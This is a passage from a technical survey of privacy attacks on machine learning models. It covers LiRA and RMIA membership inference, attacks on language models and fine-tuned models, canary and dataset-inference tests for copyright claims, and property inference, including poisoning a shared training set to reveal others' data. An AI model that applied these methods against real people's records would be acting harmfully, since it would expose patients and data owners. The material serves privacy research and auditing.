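A score of 4.2 is 11 times as likely if the hospital used the record in training as if it didn't. For an easier record, whose score averages 5 with the record in training and 4 without it, the same score is only about 0.74 times as likely, which is weak evidence against membership. A single threshold would treat both records alike because their scores are equal.

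A ratio of 11 would not satisfy a cautious attacker, though. To wrongly flag Ana's record in only one of every thousand models trained without it, the attacker would need a score above about 5.1, where the ratio is about 65. Only 14% of models trained on her record would produce a score that high.

No test at a given false positive rate catches more members than one based on the likelihood ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the model to one score and assumes that the scores follow bell curves. The details of the approximation made a large difference on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a single loss threshold caught no members. Giving each record its own threshold raised this to 1.7% of members, and adding the converted scores and bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of the photograph,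 as training often does, raised it to 8.4%.

The attacker can use the same batch of shadow models for every candidate. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them, each on a random half of the data, so that every record was in 128 training sets. LiRA works just as well when the shadow models' data don't overlap with the target's, but less well at low false positive rates when those data come from a different source. A variant called offline LiRA needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the candidate record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It estimates how often such a model would score as high as the target does, which is 1.4% of the time in the example with Ana's record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, offline LiRA caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

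Unusual records are the easiest to detect. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photographs with random labels to a training set of 50,000. Including these photographs in training changed their scores much more than including ordinary photographs did. A model is unlikely to give a photograph a particular wrong label unless it has trained on that label. A patient with a rare condition may be at higher risk for a similar reason.

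### RMIA: fewer reference models

LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, because a few scores are not enough to estimate a bell curve. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) compensates by comparing the candidate record with other people's records. Its attack, RMIA, first takes the probability that the target model gives to the record's correct label and divides it by the reference models' average. If the target model gives 0.9 for Ana's record and the reference models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5.

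That might mean that the hospital trained on Ana's record, or only that its model is more confident about everybody. So the attacker calculates the same ratio for many records $z$ from the general population, and scores Ana's record $x$ by the share of them that it beats by a factor of at least $\gamma$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_z\left[\frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)/\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta)/\Pr(z)} \ge \gamma\right]$$

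Here $\Pr(x \mid \theta)$ is the target's probability and $\Pr(x)$ is the reference average. If $\gamma = 1$ and four other records have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, Ana's record has a higher ratio than three of them and scores 0.75. The score also makes it easy to set the false positive rate. With $\gamma = 1$, classifying every record that scores at least 0.95 as a training record should produce a rate of about 5%.

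With one or two reference models, RMIA identified two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that it beats LiRA at any compute budget, and argue that LiRA loses power by averaging over the comparisons that RMIA makes one by one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* disputes this for large compute budgets, citing later tests in which LiRA, with more than 128 shadow models, found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both sides agree that RMIA is better when the attacker can use only a few models.

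### What the weights and updates add

All these attacks need only a model's answers. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) studied what an attacker gains from also having the weights. Giving the attack the gradient on the candidate record helped, but giving it the network's intermediate results didn't. Training pushes the gradients on the training records towards zero. A gradient also has one entry per weight, often millions, so it can contain traces of a record that the model's answer doesn't. They tested this on a public CIFAR-100 model that they hadn't trained and that labelled 82% of new photographs correctly. A black-box attack was 54.5% accurate, and the attack with gradients was 74.3% accurate.

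In federated learning, the attacker sees the model at many points during training, and each participant returns to the same records again and again. With the same kind of model, Nasr and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Attacker | Only observes | Also interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant, who sees combined updates | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| The server, which receives each update separately | 79.2% | 82.1% |

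The attacker can interfere by changing the shared weights to increase the loss on Ana's record. If a hospital has the record in its data, its next round of training sharply reduces the gradient on that record, but this drop doesn't happen if nobody has it. A server that also isolated one participant from the others' updates reached 87.3% accuracy.

These figures are accuracies, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. The black-box attack in the comparison was also weak by later standards, since it predates LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that more recent work has found white-box attacks on finished models only marginally better than black-box ones. The remaining advantage comes from watching the updates, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do.

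### Why accuracy gave way to true positives at low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues compared the main attacks under the same conditions, with 256 shadow models where an attack needed them. Two of the earlier attacks they included account for each record's difficulty. Sablayrolles and colleagues set a separate loss threshold for each record, midway between its average loss on models trained with it and its average loss on models trained without it. Long and colleagues make confident guesses only about outliers.

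| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Threshold per record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
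| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Apart from LiRA, the attacks rank in nearly opposite orders by accuracy and by true positive rate at a low false positive rate. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold was right 78% of the time but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Long and colleagues' attack was barely more accurate than chance, but it identified nearly 5% of members at the same false positive rate. AUC is no better a guide than accuracy. Carlini and colleagues tried several ways of calculating LiRA's score that all had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their true positive rates at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude.

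### When members are rare

In these tests, half the candidates are members. An attacker with a list of everyone in Ana's city faces much worse odds. The share of accusations that are right, called precision, depends on the share $\pi$ of candidates who are members:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the list has 100,000 names, of which 1,000 (1%) are in the training set, and the attack has a true positive rate of 10%. It correctly flags 100 members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about half of the flagged names are members. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 990 non-members, and only about 9% of the flagged names are members.

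The same arithmetic applies to a single person. If Ana had an even chance of being in the data, the ratio of 11 from the LiRA example would raise that probability to 92%. If she had a 1% chance, the same ratio would raise it only to 10%.

Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates to precision because the share of candidate records that are members may be unknown. These rates make attacks easier to compare, but they aren't enough for a person to judge how likely an accusation of membership is to be correct. An attack with 50% precision can still do harm. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the attack raises the probability that a flagged record is a member from 1% to 50%, and an employer or insurer might act on that.

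### LiRA under realistic conditions

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated the danger because the target models were too confident about their training data, the testers set thresholds using the target's own list of members, and half the candidates were members. They changed all three conditions but kept LiRA's 256 shadow models, using each model in turn as the target.

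Their copy of the original CIFAR-10 set-up shows that accuracy can hide overfitting. The model was right on 99.9% of its training photographs and 93.6% of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. They then used stronger regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a model from memorising. They made more random changes to the photographs, randomly switched off parts of the network, and increased the penalty on big weights. The loss ratio fell to 1.9. In a further version they used transfer learning, which means adapting a model already trained on a large public collection, and the ratio was 1.4.

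The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with the threshold set from the shadow models to aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | TPR | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularisation and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

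The model became both more accurate and harder to attack. Across 41 configurations, LiRA was consistently more successful where the loss ratio was higher, so developers can check that ratio as a warning sign without running an attack. The transfer-learning result covers only the photographs used to adapt the model and doesn't show whether the public collection used to train the original model is safe.

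An attacker can try to regain precision with a stricter threshold. Jebreel and colleagues also aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, which works out to 0.25 false accusations in a test with about 25,000 non-members. Thresholds set with the target's own membership list therefore produced no false accusations, and precision was 100% whatever the share of members. With thresholds from the shadow models and 1% members, average precision was 95% for the original training, 67% when regularisation was added, and 49% when transfer learning was added too. In the transfer-learning case, the attack found fewer than one member in a thousand, and precision varied greatly between target models. An attacker wouldn't know whether the hospital's model was one of those where most accusations were right.

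Jebreel and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 procedure 12 times, changing only the random choices in training. In each run, they listed the records that LiRA flagged at the strictest threshold. For any two lists, about half of the combined records appeared on both. Of the 4,833 records that LiRA flagged at least once, it flagged only 367 (7.6%) in all 12 runs. At a looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, this share rose to 15.2%, but LiRA flagged more than 18,000 of the 50,000 photographs at least once.

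The flagged records may still have been exposed. Each run trained new models, and a record may leak from one model but not from another. If a patient's record leaks from the model the hospital releases, that patient is exposed even if a different random start would have prevented the leak. The instability is mainly a problem for an auditor who wants to find the few most vulnerable patients, perhaps to remove their records before training again, because a list from one run would miss many of the patients at risk in the next.

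LiRA's ranking of the records is more stable than its list of records above a threshold. The rank correlation over all records averaged 0.83 between pairs of runs, where 1 would be an identical order. The top 1%, or 500 records, still changed considerably. Two runs shared 330 of these records on average, and all 12 runs shared 134. But about 90% of the records that dropped out stayed within the top 6%. Taking the top 2.24% from each run gave about 368 records common to all 12 runs, as did the strictest threshold, but it selected only 2,280 different records in total, compared with 4,833 for the threshold. An auditor can therefore use LiRA to choose a broad group of patients for extra protection, preferably after several runs, but shouldn't treat the top few patients from one run as the only people at risk.

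## Testing membership inference on language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The strongest membership attacks compare the target model with many reference models, but few people can afford to train dozens of large language models to attack one. For several years, researchers relied on attacks that needed less computation, and often tested them on data where an attack could score well without detecting membership. More careful experiments have since found that training on a text once leaves a trace in the model, but usually one too faint to identify that text with confidence. The trace is much stronger when the text is repeated during training.

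### Why language models are a hard case

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five common attacks on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. For most attacks and types of text, the results were close to guessing. They attribute this partly to the huge amount of training data and to developers training on it for only about one pass. Unlike an image classifier, which usually trains on each photograph many times, a language model may train on a document once, among many millions of others, so the document has little influence on the final weights.

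Membership is also less clearly defined. A news agency's report may appear on hundreds of websites with small changes. If a developer leaves one copy out of the training data, the model still learns nearly all of its sentences from the others. An attack that flags the missing copy has correctly detected that the model was trained on the text, but the test counts this as a false positive. Duan and colleagues found that such overlap considerably lowers the measured success of attacks.

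### Scores that need no reference model

Without reference models, an attacker has to judge a text by the target model's own probabilities. The simplest score is again the loss, averaged over the text's $T$ tokens:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Repetitive or formulaic text has a low loss under any model. One correction divides the loss by the text's length after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses to a short length, so this division raises its score and makes it look less like training data. Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%.

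Suppose a sentence in Ana's medical record has five tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.6. The fourth token is the name of a rare disease. The loss is 1.09. If training on the sentence raises the probability of the disease token to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.77. The Min-20% score, which depends only on that token, falls further, from 3.9 to 2.3, but without reference models the attacker can't tell that it has changed.

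### Benchmarks that give the answer away

To test an attack, researchers need non-members, which are texts that the model didn't train on. Most developers keep their training data secret, so many researchers used texts written after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. On benchmarks like this, attacks reached AUCs of about 0.8.

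An article about a film award in February 2023 can't come from a collection made in 2016. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built simple classifiers that used only the text and never queried the model. These beat the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model leaks membership. The attack may only be detecting the period that the training data came from, which is the confusion with property inference that Salem and colleagues described. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) still includes WikiMIA among its tests of a new attack.

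In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test around OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes all the training data. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They also discarded non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, as it should in a fair test.

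Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The simple zlib score matched the best average AUC, 0.68, but reached only 0.59 on the web pages, scientific papers and code from the main stage of training. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between guessing and the best average AUC.

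### More than 4,000 models trained for one experiment

Attacks that use little compute could perform poorly because the models retain little information about individual texts, or because the attacks fail to detect it. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, then ran LiRA with 128 reference models. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of reference models can't explain the results.

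They first trained models of different sizes for one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, a "compute-optimal" ratio that should give roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation.

| Weights (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7, and its success did not rise or fall steadily with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results because they increased the training data in proportion to model size. They suggest that small differences between training runs may partly explain why the results varied. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts instead, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

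Training on the same data more than once increased the leak. The attack's AUC against a model with 44 million weights was 0.620 after one pass over the training data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Over ten passes with a 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. (The 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table, probably because the learning rate followed a different schedule.) But at the lowest false positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

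The attack's verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many members, the chance that the attack would recognise them was close to 50%, and that chance varied considerably between models. Changing the random seed, which determines the order of the training data, could therefore change a verdict from "member" to "non-member". The attack was more reliable on the texts it scored highest, but it still made many mistakes. In a test where half the candidates were members, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts against a 140-million-weight model were members.

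The experiments also compared LiRA and RMIA, whose relative strength is disputed. LiRA did better with more than 16 reference models and RMIA did better with 4 to 16, in line with earlier tests. But LiRA also did better with only one or two, where RMIA was supposed to have the clearest lead.

### A coin flip for each document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a controlled experiment on a model that people use. AI2 trained OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. To choose these, they assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model could already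 predict them. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out. AI2's own model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as the control.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model saw the inserted document in each pair once, and a search of the training data found no earlier copy. Insertion raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to the held-out partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly affects the model's predictions.

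The reference model affects how much of this an attacker can use. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate.

| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52–0.57 | – |
| AI2's published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
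| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

No real attacker would have the twin. Even with it, the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, using one threshold for all documents. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 in 100 of the documents it flagged would not be members.

The zlib score had an AUC of only 0.517 here, compared with 0.68 for Shi and colleagues. They hadn't matched their texts by how hard they were for the model to predict, so part of their result may reflect difficulty instead of membership.

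Even the twin is not enough, because the log-probabilities of documents that the model never saw also changed. Held-out scientific papers gained 0.042 per token, almost twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being inserted, probably because the model had trained on many similar papers. An attacker who knows a document's source, and has non-members from the same source, can allow for this by setting a separate threshold for each source. That raised the average share of members caught from 3.8% to 16.5%. The share was 52% for StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but 5.5% for scientific papers.

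Papers that appeared several times in the training data were much easier to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough, since each group with repeated copies had only about 100 pairs.

The documents' effect on the model also faded as training continued. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for those inserted after step 20,000. But the early documents initially had a stronger effect because the learning rate was higher, and by the end of training both groups were about equally detectable. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used later in training were generally more vulnerable, so the pattern may depend on how the learning rate changes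 during training.

Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Banaei and colleagues gave both their model and its twin this training, using AI2's full procedure. The average effect of insertion kept 89% of its size, while the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The correlation between the strength of a document's trace before and after the training was only 0.32. The training therefore doesn't remove the leak, but it makes it hard to predict which documents will remain exposed.

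### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning. A hospital might train a public language model further on its own notes. Each record then influences the model more than it would in a web-sized collection, especially if the developer makes several passes over the data. The attacker can often also download the original model and use it as a reference model instead of training one.

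Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. At each one, they calculate $\delta$, the change in the correct token's log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The score is

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\text{sum of all increases in } \delta\text{'s direction } (\delta > 0)}{\text{sum of the sizes of all decreases } (\delta < 0)}$$

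If the increases add up to 6 and the decreases to 2, the score is 3. Wrong guesses are informative because training changes them most. A training step pushes up the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so a token that the model already predicts well hardly changes.

In the main tests, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts and used another 10,000 from the same source as non-members. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes, the attack found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best earlier attack found 17.5%.

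The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On news articles, the attack caught these shares of members at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
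| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA leaked far less at every size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so others may leak more or less.

Results on medical text vary widely. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) score a text by the share of its least likely tokens that became more likely after fine-tuning. Against a Llama model with a billion weights, at a false positive rate of 1%, they identified 42.5% of members in one set of clinical notes but only 8.2% in another.

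An attacker may not need the original model. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put a similar text in the prompt and measure how much it helps the model predict the target text. This usually helps less for members, because the model has already learned most of what it can from them. The attack had an AUC of 0.942 on a medical data set, and on news summaries it identified 51.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. It requires a service that reveals the probability of each token.

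Reference models are also taking less computation to produce. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a single model that handles images and text, then generate many random variations of its LoRA weights to use in place of separately trained reference models.

### Whether a test can prove that a text was used

Authors and publishers who sue AI developers would like to use membership inference as evidence. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined an auditor presenting such a result to a judge. They found that attacks that flagged members often flagged very similar non-members too. The developer could demonstrate this in court and argue that it had trained the model on a similar record rather than the one in question.

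Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a more general argument. To convince a court, the owner of a text $x$ has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used it. The relevant false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\left[\text{the test accuses } f \;\middle|\; f \text{ trained without } x\right]$$

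The probability is taken over repeated training runs. Measuring it would require retraining the developer's model many times without $x$. That would take far too much compute, and outsiders usually couldn't do it anyway because they don't know the rest of the training data.

The test's false positive rate on other texts that the model certainly never saw can differ from its rate on $x$. Suppose that half of all models trained without $x$ happen to have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on the other unseen texts. The false positive rate would then be zero on the other texts but 50% on $x$. If the unseen texts were written after the training cutoff, the test may also be detecting their date rather than whether they were in the training data. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that problem, but the developer may have collected data from their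 source months earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

A publisher could instead compare a published text with drafts that it kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited as evidence in a lawsuit, doesn't prove that it trained on the book itself.

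Their own solution is to plant a canary, a random string that nobody will quote. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. Later, the publisher has the model score every possible number and checks where the real one ranks. If the model never saw the number, the real one is no more likely to rank highly than any other. With $N$ possible numbers, the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ is therefore at most

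$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For a false positive rate of 1%, the real number must rank in the top 10 million out of a billion. This test needs no retraining and no knowledge of the training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks, which are statistical patterns that the owner adds to the wording before publication, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

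Canaries and watermarks don't help with texts that are already public. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) partly solves this problem by using random identifiers that the texts already contain. For each one, the method generates 127 new identifiers with the same structure. The real identifier has a 1 in 128 chance of ranking first if the model has never seen it. However, if other websites have copied the identifier, a high rank doesn't prove that the model trained on the owner's page.

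Another response is to test many texts together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only this way. In dataset inference, the owner calculates several membership scores for each text in the disputed collection and in a comparable set that the model didn't see. A statistical test then checks whether the disputed texts look more like training data than chance would explain. The test can produce false accusations if the two sets differ in ways other than whether the model saw them, as *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) points out.

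With 13 pairs of well-matched documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a collection used in training. But when they compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the sources affects all of them.

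Owners often have no unpublished texts that match their published ones, so *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating them. A small language model trains on part of the owner's collection and writes new endings for other texts in it. The test then compares the new endings with the real ones. The developer could still object that the generated endings are easier to tell from human writing than the test allows for, or that the target model learned about the real texts from pages that quote them.

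## Property inference: what were the training data like as a whole?

Property inference uses the traces that training data leave in a model to estimate a property of the data as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who were women. The attacker doesn't need to identify any patient. Accuracy varies enormously. For some models trained on hand X-rays, attackers have estimated the share of girls in the training data to within about three percentage points, but for other data the same methods did little better than a blind guess. Some early successes also turned out to depend on careless experiments.

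### A game with two populations

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) bases its definition on Yeom and colleagues' membership game. Everyone in the game knows a general population $\mathcal D$, such as all hospital patients, and two ways of altering it, $\mathcal G_0$ and $\mathcal G_1$. For example, $\mathcal G_0$ might make women 50% of the patients and $\mathcal G_1$ 30%.

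1. The trainer flips a fair coin $b$ and keeps the result secret.
2. The trainer draws a training set from $\mathcal G_b(\mathcal D)$ and trains a model on it.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses $b$.

The two populations have the same kinds of women and men and differ only in the mixture. If $\alpha$ is the share of women, the probability of drawing a record $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \alpha \cdot p(x \mid \text{woman}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot p(x \mid \text{man})$$

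As in Salem and colleagues' version of the game, the secret is the population, and the trainer draws a new data set from it every time. If the trainer instead chose between two fixed files of patients, an attacker who knew that Ana was in only one could use membership inference to test for her record and win every time, without learning anything about the share of women. With fresh samples, recognising individual patients doesn't help, so the attacker has to detect something that all samples from a population have in common.

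The definition also covers properties other than shares, such as the average number of links per paper in a citation network. Its main limitation is that the attacker needs two specific guesses to choose between. A real attacker would often prefer to estimate the share directly, which Suri and Evans test separately.

### Reading the answer from a model

The simplest attack, the loss test, needs no reference models. The attacker assembles one test set with 30% women and another with 50%, and guesses that the training data resembled whichever set the model is more accurate on. If the model gets 84% right on the first and 82% on the second, the attacker guesses that the training data had 30% women. The test fails when one set is easier for every model. If women's scans are easier to read, any model may do better on the set with more women.

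The threshold test corrects for this. The attacker trains 50 reference models on each population, finds the test set on which the two groups' accuracies differ most, and chooses the accuracy cut-off that best separates the groups. The attacker then guesses the target model's training population by checking which side of the cut-off its accuracy on that test set falls.

With white-box access, an attacker can train a classifier that takes the model's weights as input, as Ateniese and colleagues did with simpler models. This is harder with neural networks because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 32 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders, so a classifier that takes the weights as an ordinary list could treat equivalent networks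 as completely different.

Ganju and colleagues solved this problem in 2018. Their classifier applies the same learned function to the weights of every neuron in a layer, which turns each neuron into a short list of numbers. It then adds up the lists, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. It uses the results from earlier layers when it processes the next one, and predicts the population from the sums for all the layers. The classifier needs many examples. Suri and Evans trained 800 reference models for each population.

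A later black-box attack usually works better. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, compare the target model's predicted probabilities with those of reference models. For each test record $x$, they measure the difference between a reference model $N$ and the target $M$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the possible classes $c$:

$$\sum_c N(x)_c \log\frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}$$

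Suppose the target gives one scan a probability of 0.8 of showing a tumour. A reference model from the 30% population gives 0.75, and one from the 50% population gives 0.6. Their divergences from the target are about 0.007 and 0.105, so the 30% model is much closer. The attacker averages such differences over many records, repeats the comparison for many pairs of reference models, and combines the results by vote.

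In federated learning, an attacker can look for properties of the data behind a single update. Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Melis and colleagues that infers whether a particular batch has some trait, even if the training data as a whole do not. An attacker who knows the current shared weights can calculate gradients on batches with and without the trait, train a classifier to tell the gradients apart, and apply it to the updates that other participants send. This takes far less computation than training hundreds of complete models. An attacker who watches successive rounds may also notice when records with the trait first appear.

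### Poisoning the data to reveal a share

An attacker who can add records to the training data can make it much easier to infer what share of the data has a given property. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) imagine small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company wants to know how negative the others' emails are, because negative emails near the end of a financial quarter may mean disappointing results.

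Suppose the other companies contribute 1,000 emails, and none of their negative ones are spam. The attacker adds 75 negative emails falsely labeled "spam". If 5% of the others' emails are negative, the 75 false labels outnumber the 50 correct ones, and a filter that follows the majority will classify negative emails as spam. If 10% are negative, the 100 correct labels outnumber the false ones, and the filter will classify negative emails as not spam. The attacker can tell which case is true by sending the finished filter some negative emails and checking how it classifies them.

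Chase and colleagues prove that their attack works when training produces the best possible classifier for the poisoned data. In experiments on census records and emails from the energy company Enron, it was over 90% accurate when the attacker supplied 9–10% of the training data. The tasks included determining whether 5% or 10% of the records had a given property, and whether 40% or 60% did. Chase and colleagues also added a random yes-or-no feature, unrelated to the task, to every record. Ganju and colleagues' white-box attack was barely better than chance at inferring how common this feature was, while the poisoning attack was nearly perfect.

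*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needs fewer poisoned records because it uses the model's probabilities instead of only its labels. Suppose either 1% or 3.5% of 100,000 training records have some property, and the correct label is the same for all records with that property. The attacker adds 400 more records with the property but the wrong label. These make up about 29% of the records with the property in the first case and 10% in the second, so a well-calibrated model would give the correct label a probability of about 71% or 90% for such records. In a test on census data, with that amount of poison and those two shares, the attack was 96% accurate.

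The attack queries the model with many records that have the property, so it needs at most four reference models to learn what probabilities to expect in each case. It can also test whether the training data contain any records with the property, and eight poisoned records were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy. However, the attacker must know how the developer trains the model and on how much data, and must be able to obtain similar records.

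### How many records a leak is worth

An accuracy of 95% would be impressive if the attacker had to tell a population that is 50% men from one that is 52% men, but unremarkable if one population were all women and the other half men. To put attacks on a common scale, Suri and Evans measure each by $n_{\text{leaked}}$, the number of random records from the training population that would have been as useful to the attacker as the model.

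The calculation starts with an attacker who has no model and sees only $n$ such records. If the two possible shares are similar, each record provides little evidence about which is right. Suri and Evans prove that the attacker's accuracy can't exceed

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{1-r^n}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{low}}}{\alpha_{\text{high}}},\ \frac{1-\alpha_{\text{high}}}{1-\alpha_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

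Here $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{high}}$ are the smaller and larger shares. The closer they are, the closer $r$ is to 1, and the more records it takes to bring $r^n$ down. Setting this limit equal to the accuracy $\omega$ of an actual attack and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log r}$$

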